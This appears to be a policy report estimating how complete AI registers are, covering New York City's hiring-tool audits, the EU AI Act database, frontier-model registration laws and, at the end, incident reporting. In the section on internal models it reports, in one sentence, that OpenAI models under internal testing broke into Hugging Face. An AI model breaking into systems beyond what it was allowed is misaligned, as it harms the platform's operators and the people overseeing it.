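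The missing audits may also be the ones with the worst results. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the most-selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

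Withholding a bad audit can be cheaper than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A published audit with a low ratio could help job applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. In the earlier calculation, a bad audit creates a large L, while p × F depends on whether the city looks for employers that post nothing.

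### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them.

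Even the Comptroller's count is weak evidence about coverage. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the sample left out employers that had not. The potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used, so they are evidence about the accuracy of entries, not about how many are missing.

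The department relied mainly on complaints to find employers that disclosed nothing, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT supplier. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and only three reached the right department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants usually learn that a tool has scored them from the employer's notice, and a non-compliant employer doesn't give one.

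The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because the department had hardly looked at the employers most likely to be breaking the law. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it does.

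Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told clients to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, though this forecast concerns the department's work in general. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). These notices inform the people concerned but do not create a list that can be counted.

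### What the EU database will list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead puts most of the duty on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. The Act names areas in which AI can be *high-risk*, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The table shows who must register, based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law.

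| Who | What they must register |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system in a listed area | Itself and the system |
| Provider that judges its system in a listed area not to be high-risk | Itself and the system, with fewer details |
| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Itself and its use of the system |
| Private company that uses another company's high-risk system | Nothing |
| Provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply | The system, but in a national register |
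| Provider of AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product, such as a lift | Nothing in this database |

If 5,000 private employers use the same hiring tool, the database will contain one entry for the tool and none for the employers. It therefore covers almost no private deployments, by design. The exception is a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use, because it counts as the provider and must register.

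This design should reduce the recognition gap for systems. A company that sells hiring software knows what it sells, and there are far fewer such companies than employers. Classification also depends largely on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which avoids some of New York's difficulty with identical software in different offices. *Null Compliance* recommends a similar change to the city's law.

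A provider's entry for a high-risk system gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, the information it uses, its basic logic and the countries where it is available. It also includes the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration that the system meets EU rules. It does not include the number of customers or people affected, so the database alone is not enough to calculate weighted coverage. Providers must keep the system's status up to date, including whether they have withdrawn or recalled it. This should limit stale entries, but only if providers remember to report products they no longer sell.

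The EU database has a secure section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read this section, and its entries have fewer fields. The systems count as registered, but outside researchers cannot compare the entries with their own lists, as they could with Britain's public records.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

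A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it operates in a listed area. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must also apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
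- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout could probably rely on the first condition, but software that predicts which applicants will perform well probably could not rely on any of them.

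The original Act required providers to register these exempted systems too. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed removing this requirement as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the law. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to authorities on request, but the public would have had no record that the systems existed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duty to register systems that providers consider not to be high-risk, and describes their registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates the final votes to June 2026. The regulation removes two items from the entry: the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk,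 and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still give its own details, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions it relies on.

So the public will learn which exception a provider has claimed, such as the one for preparatory work, but not why. This will make it harder for outside researchers to spot bad arguments. Regulators lose less, because they can see from the entry which company to ask and can still demand the full assessment. Under the Commission's proposal, a hiring tool missing from the database could have been either lawfully exempt or unlawfully unregistered, the same ambiguity the Cornell students faced in New York.

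A provider that thinks its product is outside the listed areas still does not have to register it or document an assessment under this rule. An analytics company might say that its software measures "team performance" and has nothing to do with managing workers. People using the database will be able to count the providers that claim an exception, but not those that decided they didn't need one.

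### Later dates and older systems

The amended law postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The database takes entries only for the listed areas, so the December 2027 date applies to it. Until then, the number of entries will be a poor measure of compliance.

The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market or in use on that date. It applies to them only if their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private employer can therefore keep using a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027, and the provider may never have to register it.

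If the number of systems stays constant and providers replace or significantly redesign a fifth of the exempt ones each year, 64% of the systems in use (0.8 × 0.8) would still be exempt after two years. Even with perfect compliance, the database would contain only 36% of systems at the end of 2029, after those two years, and 67% after five years. Coverage would rise faster if the market grew quickly, since new systems are not exempt. But the exemption gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

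### Estimating coverage

The estimates below are for a broader register than the EU's, in which every organisation, public or private, would have to list each of its covered uses of AI. They are judgements based on a register about five years old, in a country that enforces registration no better than the governments described so far.

For public bodies, I take the recognition and filing values from the section on government inventories. The scope values in that section apply only to bodies covered by an inventory law, which I assume account for 60% of all public uses (range 40% to 85%). Multiplying the two shares and rounding puts 40% of public uses within scope (range 20% to 75%). I keep the low value for recognition at 20%, partly because governments still depend on agencies to report their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)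 describes the same practice in New York City's administration.

Private high-risk uses are those in areas such as hiring, credit and education. I assume the law exempts older systems, as the EU's does. If companies replace or redesign 10%, 20% or 35% of these older systems each year, the law will apply to 41%, 67% or 88% of uses after five years. Nobody has measured the replacement rate.

The recognition share is even harder to estimate. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, classified 106 company AI systems under a draft of the AI Act and judged 18% to be high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear. The final law has different exceptions, so these figures are largely out of date, but they show how much room a company may have to decide in its own favour. If half of the unclear systems were high-risk and companies registered only the clearly high-risk ones,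 they would recognise 18 of every 38 high-risk systems, or 47%. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, they would recognise 18 of every 58, or 31%.

| Share of private high-risk uses | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within scope | 40% | 65% | 90% | EU exemption for older systems, with three replacement rates |
| Recognised | 10% | 40% | 80% | New York employers' replies (3 of 26); appliedAI's unclear cases; US agencies' high-impact labels |
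| Filed | 40% | 65% | 90% | US trial results posted on time; all US trial results posted; New York employers |

The high filing value is based on the 20 New York employers that had posted an audit, a notice or both, of which 18 had posted an audit. The low recognition value is pessimistic because it counts every employer that replied as a user of a covered tool.

The third group is all business uses, including chatbots that draft emails and software that forecasts sales. A law limited to high-risk AI would not cover most of them. I assume 18% of business uses are high-risk, with a range from 5% to 38%. The central and high values follow appliedAI's sample, and the low value allows for the many everyday uses that such a sample would miss. Multiplying these shares by the scope values for private high-risk uses gives low, central and high estimates of 2%, 12% and 34% of business uses within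 scope. I keep the same values for recognition and filing.

| Uses of AI | Low coverage | Central coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 2% | 22% | 62% |
| Private, high-risk | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| All business uses | 0.1% | 3% | 24% |

The true figure is probably well inside these ranges, unless a country does badly or well on all three shares. The central estimates divide every 100 uses as follows.

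| Uses of AI | Outside scope | Not recognised | Not filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 60 | 16 | 2 | 22 |
| Private, high-risk | 35 | 39 | 9 | 17 |
| All business uses | 88 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

For private high-risk uses, recognition is the largest problem. Perfect recognition would raise coverage from 17% to 42%, while perfect filing would raise it to 26%.

Widening the law to every business use of AI would bring all those uses within its scope, but companies would find it harder to recognise everything they had to register, since few know about every AI feature in their software. The US tax agency recognised at most 19% of its uses in its first inventory. If companies also recognised 19% and filed 65% of those, coverage would be 12%. That is four times the central estimate, but the extra entries would mostly describe harmless tools.

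### Adding a gatekeeper

Insurers could refuse liability cover, or large customers could refuse contracts, unless a company gives a registration number for each high-risk use of AI. Some companies would then learn of the duty to register, and those that already knew would have a reason to file, but the scope gap would not change.

The result depends on how many uses the gatekeeper reaches. I assume 20%, 50% and 80%, without direct evidence. Where it does reach them, I assume that the request halves the share of covered uses that go unrecognised. Filing then rises to 84%, 94% or 98%, the range of British registration rates for clinical trials, for which medical journals are a gatekeeper. The central estimate for private high-risk uses becomes

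0.65 × (0.5 × 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.65) ≈ 30%

The first product inside the brackets covers uses that the gatekeeper reaches, and the second covers the rest. For public bodies, the gatekeeper would be a budget office that refuses to pay for unregistered AI.

| Uses of AI | Without a gatekeeper (low, central, high) | With a gatekeeper (low, central, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 2%, 22%, 62% | 3%, 26%, 67% |
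| Private, high-risk | 2%, 17%, 65% | 5%, 30%, 76% |
| All business uses | 0.1%, 3%, 24% | 0.2%, 6%, 29% |

Coverage of private high-risk uses rises substantially but stays far below what China's app stores probably achieve for popular apps. An app store can examine the product it is asked to list, whereas an insurer sees only a form, on which a company can write that it has no high-risk AI. A false answer might invalidate the policy, but a company that has persuaded itself that its tool is exempt may believe its answer is true. The figures for public bodies may also be too optimistic, since Britain's spending rule did not visibly speed up publication.

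The EU already has a gatekeeper of this kind for systems. Article 26 of the AI Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database. Private buyers could adopt the same rule voluntarily. This is much more practical now that exempted systems will stay in the database, because a buyer can ask every seller of hiring software for an entry, whether or not the seller considers its product high-risk. For the first few years, though, many products will be too old to need one.

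## Frontier models: proposals, laws and likely coverage

The few companies that can afford to train a frontier model are mostly well known, so a register of these models should be much easier to complete than a list of every employer's hiring tools. But companies keep some models that outsiders never see, and regulators have to decide which versions of a model need their own entry.

### Three proposals

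*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made an early proposal. Developers would confidentially tell a government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The threshold for registration would be near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

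This would turn every customer into a gatekeeper. In the sum from the first section, B becomes the developer's sales in that country, while L stays small because registration would bring no other duties at first. Hadfield and colleagues expect most of those who comply to mean no harm, and argue that this is useful because developers who evade the register will then merit closer attention. But the government can notice a missing developer only if it has some other way of learning that the developer's model exists.

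*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, develops the idea in more detail. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year, which should limit outdated entries. The government could fine developers a percentage of annual turnover, but the main pressure would again come from customers, who would have to check that a model was registered. Developers could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. This would reduce paperwork but make the number of entries a poor guide to the number of models.

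McKernon and colleagues reject making licences or mandatory safety standards part of the register. This seems wise, given the Malawian businesses that accepted a certificate but refused a tax number. However, the proposal also lists measures a register could make possible later, including audits, licensing and limits on who may use a model. A developer's lawyers may count some of those future duties as part of L.

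*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some amount. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. Each company knows its spending from its accounts, so it would have little room to claim that the law did not apply. Regulating the company would also cover everything it builds, including models it never releases.

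They mainly argue that training compute is becoming a poor measure of what a model can do. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Shortly before, OpenAI had released o1, which does better on many tasks when given more computing time to answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A spending threshold would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it, but would miss an equally capable model from a small company. A list of companies also does not show how many models each one has.

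### What the laws require

The laws in New York, California and the European Union borrow from both approaches.

| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers provide | A statement about the company | Published reports, and risk assessments sent to the state | A notice to the Commission about each model |
| When | Before operating in the state, from January 1, 2027 | At release, and about every three months for internal use | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that they will |
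| Largest fine | $1,000 a day for not filing | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's rule looks the strictest. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important details change. The state will publish the names of the companies that file. The law does not require a list of models, although the office in charge can require more information.

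The fine for not filing is at most $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the register's running costs. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that fine is less than 0.1% of revenue. The ban on operating may matter more, since a large company would struggle to explain to investors why it was breaking the law over a short form. Filers also have a small reason to report a rival that has not filed, because they share the running costs and another contributor should lower everyone else's bill.

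California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A laboratory funded by investors and with little revenue could therefore train a very large model and avoid those duties.

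Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each model when they release it. They must also send California their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But no one has to enter the models on a central list. The published reports form a scattered register, as New York City's audits of hiring tools do. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving public bodies the power to check. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

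The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the best-known companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published safety frameworks. It is less clear whether they file everything they should. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to. If the accusation is right, the filing gap extends to one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

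### The EU's notices and its missing list

Only the EU requires a notice for each model. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know before the run ends. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it makes that argument in the notice, so the Commission still learns about the model.

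The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold that seems as risky as those above it. It may not do so often at first. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority to the rules on designation criteria.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. Nobody outside the Commission can check whether the notices are complete.

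Some evidence of how well providers comply comes from a related duty in the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP, to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) looked for these summaries just after enforcement began. It found 39 and counted another 20 as missing, which implies coverage of 66%. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Luna is the base for Sol, but the lab could not tell whether it is. The true coverage may be higher than 66% because some summaries were very hard to find.

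This was an early test, because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2, 2026. Bertuzzi reported in March that larger providers had been more hesitant than some smaller ones to share information. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

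American drug sponsors ignored large fines that nobody imposed, so the chance of detection matters too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers as the preferred first step. But on August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A formal request to a named company resembles the FDA's warnings, which worked much better than the unused fines, and 36 people are enough to send one to every frontier developer.

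### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model qualified. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that outsiders estimate exceeded the threshold.

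A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials may learn a great deal from this access, but the framework does not create a public list. The government also wants a federal law that would override state rules, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. If companies expect New York's duty to disappear, they have the same reason to wait as the owners who delayed their filings under the Corporate Transparency Act. The effect should be smaller here because the form is short and there are few companies.

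### How many frontier models there are

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Its table lists 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, but the entries stop in mid-2025.

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Meta, xAI and Inflection | United States | 2 each |
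| NVIDIA | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 |
| ByteDance and Huawei | China | 1 each |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

Nearly all these totals are estimates. Epoch labels nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Inflection-2 is the only model for which Epoch cites a total reported by the developer. For some of the others, developers published enough details, such as the model's size and the amount of training data, to calculate the total.

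When developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute was known. Epoch tested this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Epoch thinks another 22 models fall below the threshold but cannot rule out that they exceed it.

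Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. An Epoch AI summary puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. It also reports that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, there should now be much larger runs that outsiders cannot measure.

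Estimates since then have to come from forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started from about 30 released models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and predicted 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 65 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. A government that wants to keep its register short will have to raise the threshold, but the register will then omit models that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

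### What slips through

The largest omission may be models that companies use only internally. Epoch's counts exclude any model that its developer has never revealed. The EU's rules are ambiguous about these models. The Commission expects developers to notify it while a model is still in development, but the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026) argues in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that a model its developer does not intend to release may escape the Act's duties altogether. Such models can still do harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

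California's law reaches further because it covers companies that have begun training a model. But a single assessment of the risks from internal use could cover several internal models without listing them.

Further training also makes it harder to decide what counts as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, although R1 was a significant model in its own right. The EU's guidelines offer only indicative criteria for when a modified model counts as new, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. California adds the compute from later training to the original total, as WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains. A model first trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore exceed the state's 10^26 threshold once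 further training used another 1.1 × 10^25, perhaps months after its release.

*Distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to handle. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute spent on producing such training data should count towards the total. They also ask about failed runs. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the finished model and another 3 × 10^24 on work it discarded after a crash. The total is above the EU threshold only if the discarded work counts. Frontier developers know the law exists, so their recognition gap will come mostly from questions like these.

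Developers abroad may not file even when their models are on sale. AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named seven others with recent models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many of their models have *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A ban on using unregistered models would put pressure on cloud companies that offer them to customers, but hardly any on people who have already downloaded them.

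### Chip sellers and cloud companies as notifiers

Training at this scale requires thousands of specialised chips, so the companies that sell or rent them could report large customers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A regulator would therefore need reports from only a few firms to cover most of that computing power.

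A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for NVIDIA's H100, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 289 days to reach 10^26. The largest data centre in Epoch's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could reach 10^26 in just over four days.

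The chips used to train models can also run them to answer users' questions, and a cloud company may not know how much a customer uses them for each. Reports of heavy use would therefore include many customers that had not trained a model. A hospital can report that a birth took place, but a cloud company can usually report only that a customer could have trained a model, so its report should alert the registrar rather than create an entry.

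Some developers would also be reporting on themselves. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Meta owns its data centres. xAI trained Grok-3, the largest model in Epoch's table, in its own data centre, so no cloud company could have reported it. Chip sellers could fill part of this gap by reporting their sales, but a developer can use the same chips for many models over several years. A sales record shows who can train a frontier model, so it suits a register of companies better than a register of models.

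Notification would help regulators most with developers they have never heard of and with large internal runs. A customer could still split its work between several cloud companies or rent chips abroad, so regulators would have to combine reports from different firms and countries.

### Estimating coverage

The estimates below are all judgements about a register like the EU's after a few years of operation, in which developers notify a large jurisdiction of each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The real cases are all the world's frontier models, including internal models, capable models below the threshold, and *derivatives*, meaning further-trained or distilled models that differ enough from the original to pose new risks.

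"Large Western developers" here means OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They made 23 of the 33 models in Epoch's table (70%). Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33, and the five companies account for 87% of that compute. Nobody has counted internal models or derivatives, so the shares for those two groups are assumptions. The compute share for derivatives is small because it includes only the compute used for additional training.

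| Group | Share of models | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Released by large Western developers | 35% | 65% |
| Released by others | 15% | 10% |
| Internal only | 20% | 20% |
| Derivatives | 30% | 5% |

The next table gives low, central and high values for each link in the coverage chain.

| Group | Within scope | Recognised | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by large Western developers | 75%, 90%, 100% | 80%, 95%, 100% | 66%, 94%, 98% |
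| Released by others | 35%, 60%, 90% | 60%, 80%, 95% | 13%, 50%, 94% |
| Internal only | 5%, 30%, 80% | 50%, 80%, 95% | 40%, 70%, 94% |
| Derivatives | 5%, 20%, 50% | 10%, 40%, 80% | 40%, 65%, 90% |

For large Western developers, the scope values allow for small but capable models. Epoch thinks three of OpenAI's "mini" models are below 10^25 FLOP. If these were counted alongside the 23 models above that threshold, 88% of the total would be within scope, or 73% for OpenAI alone. The low recognition value comes from the US agencies that kept the high-impact label on about 80% of risky uses. The central value is higher because a developer has less room to dispute a number than a phrase like "principal basis". The filing values come from the EU's training-data summaries (66%) and from British registration rates for commercial trials (94%) and trials of medicines (98%).

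For other developers, the central scope value is 60%, or 33 of 55. It assumes that Epoch's 33 models are above the threshold and that its 22 uncertain ones are capable models below it. The low value also allows for models that their developers do not offer in the jurisdiction, and the high value allows for a broader legal definition. The recognition range is centred on the American agencies' 80% and is wide because smaller developers have less legal advice. The low filing value is one in eight, the share of Chinese providers with a summary. This is pessimistic, because summaries for some models are not due until 2027. The central filing value is roughly halfway between the low value and the British rate for commercial trials.

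No measurement supports the scope values for internal models. The low value fits a law whose duties begin at release, and the high value fits one whose duties begin with training. The recognition values range from about the share of high-risk systems that German companies might have recognised (47%) to the central value for large developers. The low filing value is the share of American trial results posted on time, and the central value is the share posted at all. Trial results are a fair comparison because outsiders often cannot tell when one is missing, and the company knows before posting a result whether it will be embarrassing.

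The recognition and filing values for derivatives are the same as those for private high-risk uses of AI, because many of the companies involved will not think of themselves as developers. The scope values are guesses about how strictly regulators will define a new model.

| Group | Low coverage | Central coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by large Western developers | 40% | 80% | 98% |
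| Released by others | 3% | 24% | 80% |
| Internal only | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| Derivatives | 0.2% | 5% | 36% |
| All, by count | 15% | 37% | 71% |
| All, weighted by compute | 26% | 58% | 88% |

The register would probably cover most well-known models and a little over half of the computing power (58% in the central estimate). That estimate depends heavily on the share of computing power that goes into internal models. If the share were 40% instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to 48%.

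The same method can compare ways of improving the register. Suppose requiring customers to check for registration raised filing to 98% for large Western developers and 80% for others. Suppose also that a clearer law brought 90% of internal models within scope, and that reports from cloud companies and chip sellers raised recognition and filing of internal models to 95% each.

| Change | Coverage by count | Weighted by compute |
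|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 58% |
| Customers must check for registration | 40% | 62% |
| The law covers internal models | 43% | 65% |
| Cloud companies and chip sellers report | 39% | 60% |
| The law covers internal models, and these companies report | 50% | 71% |

Customer checks, the main mechanism in both registry proposals, add little here because they mostly pressure companies that would file anyway, and an internal model has no customers to do the checking. Third-party notification also adds little by itself, because a regulator who learns of an internal run can do nothing if the developer had no duty to report it. It adds much more when combined with a reporting duty that covers internal models.

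### One missing developer

With so few developers, a registry could miss many models if even one or two companies don't file, and an average filing rate doesn't show this risk. The table uses the 25 models for which Epoch gives a compute estimate and assumes that every company files except those named.

| Missing from the register | Coverage by count | Weighted by compute |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (2 models) | 92% | 61% |
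| Anthropic (5 models) | 80% | 77% |
| Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei (4 models) | 84% | 93% |

Losing xAI matters so much because Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of the estimated compute. That share is too high, because the total leaves out eight models from OpenAI and Google that have no estimate, and newer models have since changed it. But the compute used for the largest model has been growing so fast that one recent model will often account for more than many older ones combined.

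Compute does not measure danger either. The three Chinese companies account for only 7% of the compute in the table, but a capable model with open weights may be riskier than a larger one that its developer can switch off.

Because the population is small, regulators can take a list such as Epoch's and ask each company about every model by name. They do not need a dual-record estimate, which would be unreliable with lists this short. The AI Office has already begun to work this way. Zhang reports that its first requests went to more than 30 providers. Outsiders could do the same check if the Commission published its list. Neither check would find a developer that had kept its existence secret. Regulators would need the chip and cloud records to do that.

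### Whether a list of ten famous companies is worth having

The public part of New York's register will add little, because it will list only the names of companies already known to build frontier models. The confidential part is more useful, because it gives officials someone to call in an emergency and shows who owns the private companies. However, officials would not learn from it what those companies are training.

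The objection is much weaker against a register of models. Only one of the 33 models in Epoch's table has a training compute figure reported directly by its developer. Outsiders had to estimate the rest, sometimes with errors large enough to put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold. But a notice to the Commission has to include the information that shows the model met the condition, so the Commission can learn, before the model is released, what Epoch has to estimate.

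Requiring an entry also makes it easier to punish companies that fail to file or make false statements. Once a company has a duty to file, a missing entry is a breach that a whistleblower can report. New York can fine a developer for false information in its statement, and California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The list may not stay short. If the forecasts are roughly right, more than a hundred released models will be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, including some from companies that few people can name today. The forms, contacts and checks are easier to set up while there are only a dozen developers. But a register of only released models would mostly confirm what is already public, so the case for having one depends on whether it also includes the models that companies don't release.

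## AI incidents: laws, public databases and likely coverage

A model can be registered at any time while it exists, but an AI incident may be over in minutes, and the people who know most about it are often the ones it embarrasses. A developer usually loses something by reporting an incident, like relatives whose pension income stops when they report a death. The closest comparison for which reporting has been measured is the side effects of medicines, which regulators have asked doctors to report for decades.

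### Side effects that doctors do not report

To estimate how many side effects go unreported, researchers can monitor patients closely and check which of the reactions they find had been reported to the authorities. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, these studies produced 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported, with a median of 94%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

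Severity improved reporting less than one might expect. General practitioners left a smaller share of serious reactions unreported than of reactions overall, but hospitals still failed to report most serious reactions. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives figures for three kinds of severe reaction.

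| Reactions | Share reported |
|---|---|
| All studies in the 2006 review (median) | 6% |
| Specific serious reactions in the same review (median) | 15% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin peels away (674 Canadian cases) | 4% |
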